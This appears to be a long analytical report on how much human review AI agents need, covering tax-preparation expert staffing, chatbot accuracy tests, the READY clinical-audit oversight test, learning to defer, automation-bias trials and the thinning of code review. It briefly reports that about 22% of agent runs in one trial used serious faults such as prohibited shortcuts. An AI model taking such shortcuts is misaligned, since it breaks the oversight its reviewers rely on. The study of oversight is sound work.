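Claims under Intuit's guarantee would be a poor measure of the errors that remain after review, because a mistake leads to a claim only if a tax authority finds it and imposes a penalty or interest, and the customer applies in time. The guarantee gives Intuit a financial reason to avoid errors that the IRS is likely to notice, but much less reason to find a missed deduction that nobody will question.

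### How many experts a live service needs

The formula in the first section gives the total hours of review in a season. A live service also has to plan for when the questions arrive. Let *λ* be the number of questions arriving per hour and *h* the hours an expert spends on each. The offered load is

*R* = *λ* · *h*.

*R* is the average number of experts who would be busy if nobody had to wait. If 300 questions arrive each hour and each takes 20 minutes, *R* is 100.

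A hundred experts would not be enough, because questions arrive irregularly. In a quiet spell some experts sit idle, and they can't use that time to answer questions nobody has asked yet. In a busy spell a queue forms, and with no spare experts it tends to keep growing. If customers call independently of one another, the number of questions in progress varies around *R* with a standard deviation of about √*R*. The square-root staffing rule adds a multiple of this as a reserve:

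staff ≈ *R* + *β*√*R*.

The manager chooses *β*, and a higher value means fewer people wait. With *β* = 1, a load of 100 needs 110 experts and a load of 10,000 needs 10,100. The reserve shrinks from 10% of the load to 1%. In the standard model of a call centre, about 22% of callers have to wait in either case. Those who do wait an average of

*h* / (staff − *R*),

which is two minutes in the smaller service and 12 seconds in the larger one.

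A large pool of experts is therefore more efficient and answers questions faster, but the gain is limited. Handling a hundred times as many questions still takes about 92 times as many experts, because nearly all of them are needed just to keep up with the volume.

Intuit reports that thousands of experts spent 125,000 hours serving customers on one recent April 15. In 2026 its online experts were available for 19 hours on that date, from 5 a.m. to midnight Pacific time. If the 125,000 hours were spread evenly over 19 hours, about 6,600 experts would have been busy at once. The square-root staffing rule, which adds spare staff equal to the square root of the number busy, would add only about 81 more. The real peak was probably higher, although some of the hours may have gone to preparing returns, which can be put off longer than answering a call.

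At this size, a bad forecast matters far more than random variation. If Intuit expected a load of 6,600 and the actual load was 10% higher, it would be short by 660 experts, eight times the reserve. Every hour of that shortage would leave nearly 2,000 twenty-minute questions unanswered. A late change in tax law or a confusing new form could easily cause such an error by prompting many customers to call about the same thing. Intuit offers "unlimited" expert help, but under its terms "unlimited" refers to the number of contacts, and waiting times vary.

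### An evening at the deadline

Suppose a service like Intuit's receives 9,000 questions in the busiest hour of April 15, and each takes an expert 20 minutes. The table shows what happens as the company makes three improvements in turn and then doubles its number of customers. All the numbers are invented, and *β* is 1 throughout.

| Situation | Questions per hour for experts | Minutes each | Load | Experts needed |
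|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9,000 | 20 | 3,000 | 3,055 |
| An agent answers the easiest third | 6,000 | 26 | 2,600 | 2,651 |
| Software also prepares each case | 6,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 2,045 |
| The company also splits experts into ten specialties | 6,000 | 18 | 1,800 | 1,934 |
| Customers double | 12,000 | 18 | 3,600 | 3,790 |

Answering a third of the questions automatically removes only 13% of the load. The agent answers the easy questions, which would have taken eight minutes each, so the average for the rest rises from 20 minutes to 26. Calendar.help had the same problem when its awkward requests collected in the third tier. A company that assumed the average would stay the same would plan for a load of 2,000 and be about 600 experts short.

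The second improvement shortens the calls. An expert often begins by asking what the customer has entered and which documents she has. Software can collect this before the call, and Intuit's call notes already save customers some repetition. In August 2026 Intuit said it was building an assistant that can work directly on the return and pass it to an expert "with full context". The company hasn't yet reported how much time this saves.

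Specialists can also answer faster, but dividing the experts into groups costs some of the efficiency of a large pool. If *k* equal groups share the load, each needs *R*/*k* + *β*√(*R*/*k*), and together they need

*R* + *β*√(*kR*).

Splitting the experts into *k* specialist groups makes the reserve √*k* times as large, because an idle specialist in rental property can't help with questions about shares. In the example, the shorter calls alone would reduce the number of experts needed by 203, but the split adds back 92. Specialists would have to shorten each call by about a minute to offset the larger reserve. The company could avoid some of the increase by letting idle specialists take simple questions from other groups.

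Some customers want a local expert, which divides the pool of experts further. Intuit planned nearly 600 local offices and about 20 stores for the 2026 season. Its offices also offer help online, so an expert with no visitors can still work. Full Service divides the pool more than any specialty does, because each customer gets a dedicated expert. This works because most of the preparation can wait until that expert is free, and other Full Service experts can answer urgent questions.

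In the last row of the table, doubling the number of customers raises the total well above its starting point. At TurboTax Live's 2026 growth rate of 38%, customer growth would cancel out all three savings in less than a year and a half. Intuit expects slower growth in 2027, so the savings might last longer, but more customers would still require more experts.

The peak is also expensive because it is short. Suppose the busiest hour a week before the deadline brings 2,000 questions for experts, a third of the deadline figure. Ten specialist groups would then need 677 people, compared with 1,934 on April 15. The company has to find the other 1,257 for a few days and may have little for them to do afterwards.

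Getting some customers to file earlier eases the rush at the deadline. Intuit offered Full Service for $150 to people who hadn't used it the year before, provided they filed by March 18, 2026. It presented the price as a way to attract customers, but the early deadline should also move some work out of April.

### Tests of the chatbots

The saving from letting an agent answer some questions alone is worthwhile only if its answers are good. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* describes a 2024 test in which *The Washington Post* asked the chatbots of two leading tax preparation companies 16 complex questions. The chatbots' first answers were wrong or irrelevant up to half the time.

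Sixteen questions give only a rough measure of how accurate even those versions were. If the questions had been a random sample, eight bad answers would be consistent with a true rate of bad answers anywhere from about 28% to 72%. The questions were also deliberately hard, and many customers ask simpler ones. The companies have had two more tax seasons to improve their chatbots, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate they are now.

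PYMNTS's *As Tax Deadline Approaches, Consumers Are Going to AI Before Filing* reports that *The New York Times* tested four general chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, during the 2026 tax season on eight fictional tax situations written by the tax-filing company TaxSlayer. Even with all the necessary forms, the chatbots got the refund or the amount owed wrong by an average of more than $2,000. One or two very large errors could account for much of that average.

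This test is weak evidence about TurboTax, which doesn't leave the calculation to a chatbot. The failures may also be less permanent than the newspaper suggested when it blamed the basic design of chatbots. Han and colleagues found that newer models did much better when they wrote a program to calculate the return.

Intuit argues its models are better suited to tax than general chatbots. One of its tax experts told CBS News that the company had trained them on hundreds of millions of returns and financial data points, and tax professionals had validated them. Intuit also says it tested thousands of its explanations. Neither statement includes an error rate, so customers can't tell from them how often the assistant is wrong.

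Measuring the error rate would take Intuit little time. If 300 random answers contained no errors, the 3/*n* bound would put the rate below about 1%. Checking them would take 25 hours at five minutes each, and the company spent 5,000 times as many hours serving customers on that April 15. Checking a separate sample of 300 for each of a hundred subjects would take 2,500 hours.

Without such checks, the errors are hard to see. In the deadline example, the agent answers 3,000 questions an hour. If 10% of its answers are wrong, 300 customers an hour get bad advice that no expert reviews. Some will notice and call anyway, but the rest will probably file their returns using that advice.

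### H&R Block's refusals

H&R Block, another large American tax preparation company, describes a more cautious design for its chatbot, AI Tax Assist, which it introduced in the 2024 season with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Its managers told AARP that the answers come from material selected by tax professionals. When that material doesn't cover a question, the chatbot is supposed to say it hasn't been trained on the subject yet.

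Tax professionals also help to train Intuit's assistant, so the two designs overlap, but H&R Block puts more emphasis on refusing questions. Once its professionals have checked an explanation of the home-office deduction, the chatbot can reuse it for every customer who asks. The checking therefore grows with the number of subjects and changes in the law, and hardly at all with the number of customers. The chatbot could still apply a correct explanation to the wrong person, for example by telling an employee about a deduction meant for the self-employed.

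Refusals also send work back to people. If the agent in the deadline example refused a third of its 3,000 questions and all those customers called an expert, the experts would have at least 133 more hours of work, since even the easy questions take eight minutes each. That may be worthwhile if the refused questions include most of those the agent would have answered wrongly. H&R Block's managers describe how the chatbot should work, but they give no figures for how often it refuses or how often it answers when it should have refused.

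## How much review to buy: the READY test on clinical audits

An agent that hands doubtful work to people, as H&R Block's chatbot is supposed to, can hand over too much or too little. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a test called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). An organisation decides how often the finished work has to be right, and the test is meant to find the least human review that achieves it.

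The lead authors work for Scale AI, an American company that supplies data for training AI models and builds applications that use them (Scale AI, 2026). Scale AI also sells human annotation and model evaluations, so it gains if companies decide their agents need more testing. However, the results don't favor any particular agent, and the team has opened the testbed to others.

### The cheapest rule that meets a target

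READY compares oversight policies, which are rules for when a person steps in. One such rule might be that a clinician reviews every verdict in which the agent states less than 85% confidence. The reliability *R* of a policy is the share of cases that the agent and the reviewers together get right. Its operating cost *C* is the average cost per case of running the agent and paying the reviewers. Given a target *Y*, the problem is to

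minimise *C* subject to *R* ≥ *Y*.

If no available policy reaches the target, the agent fails the test.

For a rule that sends some finished work to reviewers, reliability is a weighted average:

*R* = (1 − *f*) · *a* + *f* · *q*.

As in the first section, *f* is the review rate. The share of unreviewed work that is right is *a*, and the share of reviewed work that is right after review is *q*. The agent costs the same whether or not its work is reviewed, so if every review costs the same, the policy with the least review is the cheapest.

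Cost still matters when a firm compares agents. If a review costs $40, an agent whose review rate is ten percentage points lower saves an average of $4 per case, and the firm should prefer it unless it costs at least $4 more per case to run.

### A kidney question with four possible answers

The trial used 750 audits of hospital records from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark from mostly the same team. Clinicians wrote 25 audit questions, and the team applied each to the anonymised records of 30 patients at a single academic hospital.

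One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent finds the patient's usual level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. It then checks whether readings after the scan rose by at least 0.3 mg/dL or to at least 1.5 times that level. If the usual level is 1.0, later readings of 1.1 and 1.4 mean the verdict is yes, while 1.1 and 1.2 mean it is no. A single reading of 1.1 can't rule out a later peak, so the right verdict is "lack of data". The thresholds don't apply to a patient on long-term dialysis, so the right verdict there is "medically ambiguous".

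An agent gets full credit for a correct "lack of data" verdict, which answers the audit question. Escalation is a separate decision about whether a reviewer should check the answer.

Each of 16 agents audited all 750 cases and gave its confidence in each verdict as a percentage. Each agent had a single confidence threshold. Verdicts below it would go to a reviewer, and the rest would be accepted without review.

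### How well-ranked confidence saves review

In an invented example, two agents each get 70 of 100 audits right. Each agent's verdicts fall into five groups of 20, ordered by stated confidence. From the most to the least confident group, agent A gets 18, 17, 16, 11 and 8 right, and agent B gets 15, 15, 14, 13 and 13 right. Reviewers start with the least confident group and correctly judge 90% of the cases they see, or 18 in each group.

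| Audits reviewed | Right with agent A | Right with agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 20 | 80 | 75 |
| 40 | 87 | 80 |
| 60 | 89 | 84 |
| 80 | 90 | 87 |
| 100 | 90 | 90 |

To get 80 audits right, the firm needs 20 reviews with agent A and 40 with agent B. To get 87 right, it needs 40 with agent A and 80 with agent B. Using agent B's confidence to pick which audits to review is hardly better than picking them at random, which would give 74 right after 20 reviews.

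The AUROC, a standard measure of this ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Agent A scores about 0.75 and agent B about 0.56. The 16 real agents scored between 0.56 and 0.71, so none of them ranked its errors as well as agent A.

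Across the 16 agents, accuracy and AUROC were almost unrelated. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the best ranking and one of the lowest accuracies.

A threshold uses only the order of the confidence figures, so they don't have to be accurate for it to work. They were badly inflated for some verdicts. When the agents answered "medically ambiguous", they stated 80% confidence on average but were right 34% of the time.

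The number of distinct confidence values also matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five, so nearly every threshold would keep or escalate a large block of its verdicts together.

Chatrath and colleagues also tried sending every "lack of data" and "medically ambiguous" verdict to review, whatever the agent's confidence. Averaged over all agents and targets, this needed slightly less review than selecting cases by confidence, 48.9% of cases compared with 53.0%, because those verdicts were wrong about half the time. The team had expected it to waste reviewers' time. A rule that used both confidence and the kind of verdict would probably do better than either alone. A tax firm could likewise combine its agent's confidence with a list of deductions the agent often gets wrong.

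### Selective prediction and learning to defer

The threshold is an old idea. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) traces selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer, to a 1957 paper by Chow. The model's coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those answers. Declining more cases lowers the coverage and, if the confidence signal is any good, the risk.

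Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), start from a trained model and a maximum acceptable risk. They use sample data to choose which cases the model should decline, so that it handles as many cases as possible while the risk stays below the maximum with high probability. Their procedure is close to READY's, but it doesn't specify what happens to the declined cases, which READY counts in both reliability and cost.

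Learning to defer also takes account of the person's ability. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) use samples of an expert's past decisions to train a model together with a "rejector" that decides whether the model or the expert should handle each case. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of being right on each of two audits, one for kidney care and one for sepsis, while the clinician has a 95% chance on the kidney audit and a 60% chance on the sepsis audit. A confidence threshold treats the two audits alike, whereas a good rejector sends the clinician only the kidney audit.

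When there are several experts, choosing between them also helps. In an image-labelling experiment, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) compared a learned rule with a plain confidence threshold that passed doubtful images to a random expert. The learned rule got more accurate answers from the experts because it learned which expert suited which image. Intuit tries something similar with software that matches a customer's question to an expert's knowledge.

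*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) points out that the standard version of learning to defer assumes the expert's ability stays the same. Reviewers get tired and also learn, so a rule trained on last year's decisions may send them the wrong cases. The standard version is also weak because it gives each case entirely to the person or entirely to the model. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a task in which the model sees one clue, the expert sees another, and neither clue is enough alone. A reviewer who can read the agent's evidence and then phone the client can combine the two sources of information.

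### Choosing a rule on half the cases and testing it on the rest

Chatrath and colleagues randomly split the 750 cases into two halves. On the first half, they tried every available threshold for each agent and chose the one that required the least review. They then kept that threshold fixed and measured its reliability on the other 375 cases.

Without the second half, luck would distort the result. Suppose a threshold's true reliability is 74%. Measured on 375 cases, the figure will typically be off by about two points, so it has nearly a one in five chance of coming out at 76% or more. A search for the cheapest threshold that reaches 76% tends to pick thresholds that got there by luck, and their reliability is lower on new cases.

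To allow for this, the team required 81% on the first half for a target of 76%. On the second half, an agent qualified only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound reached the target. Across 31 targets and 16 agents, 95% of the chosen rules qualified with the five-point margin, compared with 46% without it.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 shows how the calculation works. Its frozen threshold sent 111 of the 375 cases to review and kept 264, of which 221 were right, or 83.7%. The team assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right. The estimated reliability is therefore

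0.704 × 83.7% + 0.296 × 90% ≈ 85.6%.

The 264 cases are only a sample, so the true share of correct verdicts among the cases the agent keeps could be as low as about 79.5%. With that share, the formula gives 82.6%, which is above 76%, so Sonnet 5 qualified.

| Agent | Right without review, first half | Review rate, second half | Reliability, second half | Lower bound | Qualified at 76%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
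| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

GLM-5.2 needed the least review. Its estimate was just above the target, but 375 cases weren't enough to rule out a true figure below it. The team would need new cases to test a higher threshold, because if they retested on the second half, that half would have helped to choose the rule.

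Chatrath and colleagues could try so many thresholds because changing the threshold doesn't change what the agent did. They ran each agent once per case, saved the verdicts, and worked out afterwards which ones a given rule would have escalated.

Replaying saved runs like this doesn't work for a rule that intervenes partway through a run. For example, the tax agent in the first section stopped to ask where the client's son had lived. If it had never asked, the saved record would not include the answer or what the agent would have done with it. Each candidate rule therefore needs fresh runs, with real or simulated people answering. For the 496 rules in this trial, that would have meant 186,000 runs on the second half alone. The same applies to rules like those in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which can stop a language model partway through an answer. READY allows for such rules in principle,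 but the team tested it only on finished verdicts and has not yet used it to measure how much an agent's questions help.

### Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4

The paper's main example compares GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, the middle pair in the table. Alone, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the first half right and Sonnet 5 got 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 audits. Chatrath and colleagues attribute the gap to ranking, since Sonnet 5's AUROC was 0.68 and GPT-5.4's was 0.60.

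Better ranking probably explains much of the gap, but the two agents also differed more in accuracy than their scores on the first half suggest. The paper's breakdown of results by verdict implies that, without review, Sonnet 5 got 282 of the 375 cases in the second half right (75.2%) and GPT-5.4 got 260 (69.3%). Over all 750 cases, Sonnet 5 led by nearly three percentage points. The team had picked the pair for their similar scores on the first half, and some of that similarity was luck, as it is when a threshold just reaches its target.

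The size of the gap also depends on the target. At a 71% target, the chosen rules sent 12.0% of Sonnet 5's cases and 12.5% of GPT-5.4's to review, though GPT-5.4 failed to qualify. At 80%, they sent 41.6% and 59.2%. A firm comparing agents should look at review rates over a range of targets, because at any single target the only available threshold that meets it may be much stricter than necessary.

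### If the reviewers do worse than 90%

No clinician reviewed the escalated verdicts in this trial. The 90% success rate is an assumption, and Chatrath and colleagues reran the whole procedure with other rates. The last column of the table shows the average review rate over all 16 agents and 31 targets.

| Assumed reviewer success | Sonnet 5, 76% target | GPT-5.4, 76% target | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
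| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% | 76.3% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% | 53.0% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% | 44.6% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% | 38.9% |

The difference between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 nearly disappears with perfect reviewers but grows to 27 points when reviewers are 80% accurate. At 80% accuracy, 311 of the 496 rules send every case to a person. More review is needed when reviewers are less accurate because each one adds less to reliability.

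A hospital that has already frozen its rule needs to know how accurate its reviewers must be for the agent to qualify. The minimum is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. Of the 111 verdicts that Sonnet 5 escalated, 61 were already right, so a reviewer who approved everything would score 55%. To reach 67.7%, the reviewer would have to correct about 14 of the 50 errors without changing any right verdicts to wrong ones. GPT-5.4's reviewers would have to correct about 36 of 65 errors. The next section covers what share of errors skilled reviewers catch.

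By the same calculation, reviewers with the assumed 90% accuracy would correct 39 of Sonnet 5's 50 escalated errors, a catch rate of 78%. But the team applied the 90% to every case a reviewer might see, including those where Sonnet 5 was confident. Sonnet 5 didn't escalate 264 verdicts, of which 43 were wrong. If reviewers got 90% of those cases right, 26 would still be wrong, so they would have caught only 17 of the 43 errors. People may well miss more errors when the agent sounds sure, but the team didn't measure this. If the catch rate stayed at 78%, reviewing everything would get about 94.5% of cases right instead of 90%.

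Later reviews remove fewer errors on average, whichever catch rate is assumed. The 111 escalated cases take about three reviews for each error removed. The other 264 would take about eight if the catch rate stayed constant, and 16 under the team's assumption.

The assumption also limits how high a target the test can support. *Introducing READY*, Scale AI's announcement by Xue, Chatrath and Zhu, presents it as a finding that every agent needs full review once the target reaches about 85%. With the five-point margin, a target of 85% requires 90% accuracy on the first half of the cases, which is the accuracy assumed for the reviewers. No agent's unreviewed verdicts were 90% right, so only full review could meet that requirement. Better reviewers or a smaller margin would raise the limit.

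### An answer key written mostly by AI models

The test depends on knowing which verdicts were right. For *CliniCARE-Bench*, three AI models judged each case using detailed criteria from clinicians. All three agreed on 556 of the 750 cases, and the majority verdict was used for the 183 on which they split two to one. Clinicians decided only the 11 cases in which all three disagreed. A board of clinicians also checked a subset of cases without seeing the models' verdicts.

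GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped to write this key and were also among the 16 agents tested. Neither seems to have gained much, since GPT-5.5 tied with two other agents for the best score and Gemini came in the middle. A mistake that many models share is a greater danger, because it would count as a right answer and the test would then recommend too little review. If an agent avoided a mistake that was in the key, the test would recommend too much.

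Answer keys of this kind can contain many errors. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited a different medical benchmark, whose labels came partly from a language model, and found that at least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to compute. Nothing suggests that *CliniCARE-Bench* is that unreliable, but a hospital should have its own clinicians decide the correct answers for a random sample of cases before it relies on a threshold.

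### When the cases change

Like any measured error rate, a READY result holds only for the agent and mix of cases that produced it. The trial didn't include GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5, for example, so a hospital can't use it to determine how much review those models would need. Chatrath and colleagues can recompute the rule from the saved runs if only the target or the assumed reviewer success changes.

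A hospital that adopted one of the tested agents would immediately face a different mix of cases from the one in the benchmark. The benchmark's designers deliberately balanced straightforward and difficult cases, and they warn against treating that mix as typical of a hospital. Both halves of the trial also use the same 25 questions, so the second half tests the rule on new patients but not on new questions.

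An unfamiliar kind of case does the most damage if the agent gets it wrong confidently. Suppose the share of right verdicts among those Sonnet 5 keeps falls from 83.7% to 70%, while its stated confidence stays the same. Reliability drops to

0.704 × 70% + 0.296 × 90% ≈ 75.9%,

just below the target. The review rate is still 29.6%, and the reviewers' queue looks normal because the new errors never reach it. Random checks of the verdicts the agent kept, like those Christiano proposed, would soon reveal the change, since a hundred of them would now contain about 30 errors instead of 16. Chatrath and colleagues recommend monitoring after deployment but leave its design to others.

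### Whether 76% is enough

A 76% accuracy target is too low for most professional work, since it allows 240 wrong audits in every 1,000. Even Sonnet 5's estimated 85.6% leaves 144, and the assumed reviewers would leave 100 if they looked at everything. A hospital might accept error rates like these when searching old records for patterns worth a closer look, but it couldn't reasonably discipline a doctor or report to a regulator based on a single verdict. The trial's target seems to reflect what the agents could do more than what the work requires, as it is just above the best unaided score of 75.7%.

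About 22% of the runs contained a serious fault in the investigation, such as a prohibited shortcut, but some of those still ended in the right verdict. Counting those verdicts as failures raised the average review rate from 53.0% to 69.8%. At the 76% target, Sonnet 5 then needed 41.6% review and GPT-5.4 needed 46.9%, while two other Gemini agents went from about 38% to full review. An accounting firm would have similar reasons to reject a correct deduction if its agent had no receipt for it.

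A tax firm that wanted 99% of its returns right would have to change the test. A five-point margin would require 104% accuracy on the first half, which is impossible. The second half would also have to be larger. By the 3/*n* bound, even 375 unreviewed returns without a single error would only put the error rate below 0.8%, and one error would raise the bound above 1%. If the reviewers got only 90% of their cases right, every return sent to them would also pull the total further below 99%.

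READY also counts every wrong case equally unless the organisation adds a limit on severe losses. One such limit caps the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. In a test of 375 cases, that average would be based on about four cases, too few for a reliable estimate.

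## Do skilled reviewers catch the errors?

The READY trial assumed that reviewers judge 90% of cases correctly. Experimenters can test such an assumption by giving professionals suggestions known to be wrong and counting how often the professionals correct them. The clearest experiments of this kind come from medicine, and the doctors in them scored well below 90%.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

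In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the ratings came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

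| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows how often radiologists caught a wrong suggestion, because they could get those images right only by rejecting it. Even the most experienced group corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. Reviewers with that group's rates would get the right answer on about 66% of the audits that Sonnet 5 escalated in the READY trial.

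Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, so a manager who looked only at overall accuracy would have trouble telling good reviewers from poor ones. If one suggestion in ten were wrong, the very experienced group would be right 79% of the time and the inexperienced group 74%.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals, partly because the AI was simulated. The 30% error rate was also high. People who often see wrong suggestions have more reason to be suspicious, so the catch rate might be even lower when errors are rare. But radiologists may take more care with real patients, which could raise it. The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so some of their misses may have been images they would have misjudged without one.

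In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI findings and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in an artery as a suspected aneurysm (a dangerous bulge). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

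In both studies, novices were much easier to mislead, but the results differ on how much long experience protects a reader. Thirty readings are too few to show that the very experienced readers were immune. Readers may also find it easier to reject a marked spot on a scan, which they can examine, than a rating alone. If so, source citations in a tax draft should help the accountant reviewing it.

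### Physicians who had trained to use ChatGPT

Language models give reasons for their suggestions, which could make a wrong one easier to spot or more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the model's own recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

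Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the altered ones. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the altered ones.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the altered group's cases still had sound advice. If that group did as well on the sound cases as the other group did, its share of correct diagnoses on the three flawed cases was

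2 × 76.1% − 90.5% ≈ 62%.

The researchers' adjusted estimate of an 18.3 percentage point difference would make it about 54%. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the correct diagnoses came from physicians who never saw the mistake. The catch rate among those who did see it was probably lower.

Twenty hours of training didn't solve the problem, though it may have helped. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show by how much. Haste also seems an unlikely explanation, because the physicians had more than 12 minutes per case.

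A 2026 follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy with 72 AI-trained physicians. It used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations again contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged the verdicts of three language models from different families.

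The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. The physicians got both kinds of information together, so the trial doesn't show which one helped. People had also written the errors deliberately, and three other models may spot such errors more easily than mistakes that language models tend to share.

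### Auditors who distrust the machine

No published trial seems to have had accountants, auditors or lawyers review a language model's draft with planted errors. A tax firm therefore has to guess from the medical results what share of errors its reviewers will catch. The guess could be too low, since an accountant can compare a wages line with a W-2, whereas a radiologist has no document that contains the right answer. It could also be too high, since a return has many more places where an error can occur.

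Research on auditors has looked more at the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice. Moone's *How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (2026) explains that experienced auditors who don't know AI well may be less willing to accept its output. In the researchers' own account for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), highly experienced auditors ranked analytical thinking and problem solving among their strongest skills and data analytics and IT among their weakest. The researchers then tried to make the auditors more open to the advice through self-affirmation, an exercise in which people write about something they value.

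Being more open to advice helps auditors only if the advice is mostly right. An auditor who accepts more advice of every kind will also accept more errors, so a firm that tries such an exercise should measure how often its auditors accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

Familiarity can also make people more accepting of AI. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which managers responded to an auditor's view of what a patent was worth. Managers whose companies used AI accepted a value nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when the evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a person. These managers were the auditor's clients, not reviewers, and the experiment didn't test whether they could spot a wrong valuation. Still, it suggests that the distrust some auditors feel may not last once their firms use agents every day.

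### Twice the code, and half the comments

In these experiments, people had several minutes for each case and no backlog. Software companies show what happens when work piles up, because programmers have used agents heavily for longer than accountants have. A programmer submits code changes as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it into the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, and the average active developer submitted 44.3 a month, more than double the 21.2 in early 2025.

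The company's total volume grew even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers' coverage rose from 19% to 84%.

The table applies these shares to the growth in volume. For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, there were about 310 in April 2026.

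| What a human reviewer did | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Never reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold, and approvals without comment nearly tripled. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Reviewers seem to have time for only about that much careful review alongside their other work, and to approve the rest without comment. However, an approval without comment can follow a careful reading, and some changes need no comment.

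Meanwhile, the usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes (reverts) fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

A steady merge rate is almost no evidence of how well people review, because the rate would also be high if reviewers approved everything unread. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after a change has gone into use. If the company had begun merging many changes that immediately broke the product, reverts would probably have jumped. He and colleagues reasonably take the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

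The revert rate can stay the same while review gradually gets worse, because people only revert errors they notice. Suppose 10% of changes contain an error and review catches 60% of those, leaving errors in 4% of merged changes. If people later notice and revert a quarter of them, the revert rate is 1%. Now suppose review catches only 20%, leaving errors in 8% of merged changes, and people know the code less well, so they notice and revert only an eighth. The revert rate is still 1%, although the share of merged changes with errors has doubled.

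A developer may also repair a fault without undoing the change, and a security hole may go unnoticed for years. But the AI reviewers may have caught most of the errors people no longer looked for, in which case quality did hold up. The company could find out by planting errors or by having senior developers recheck a random sample of merged changes.

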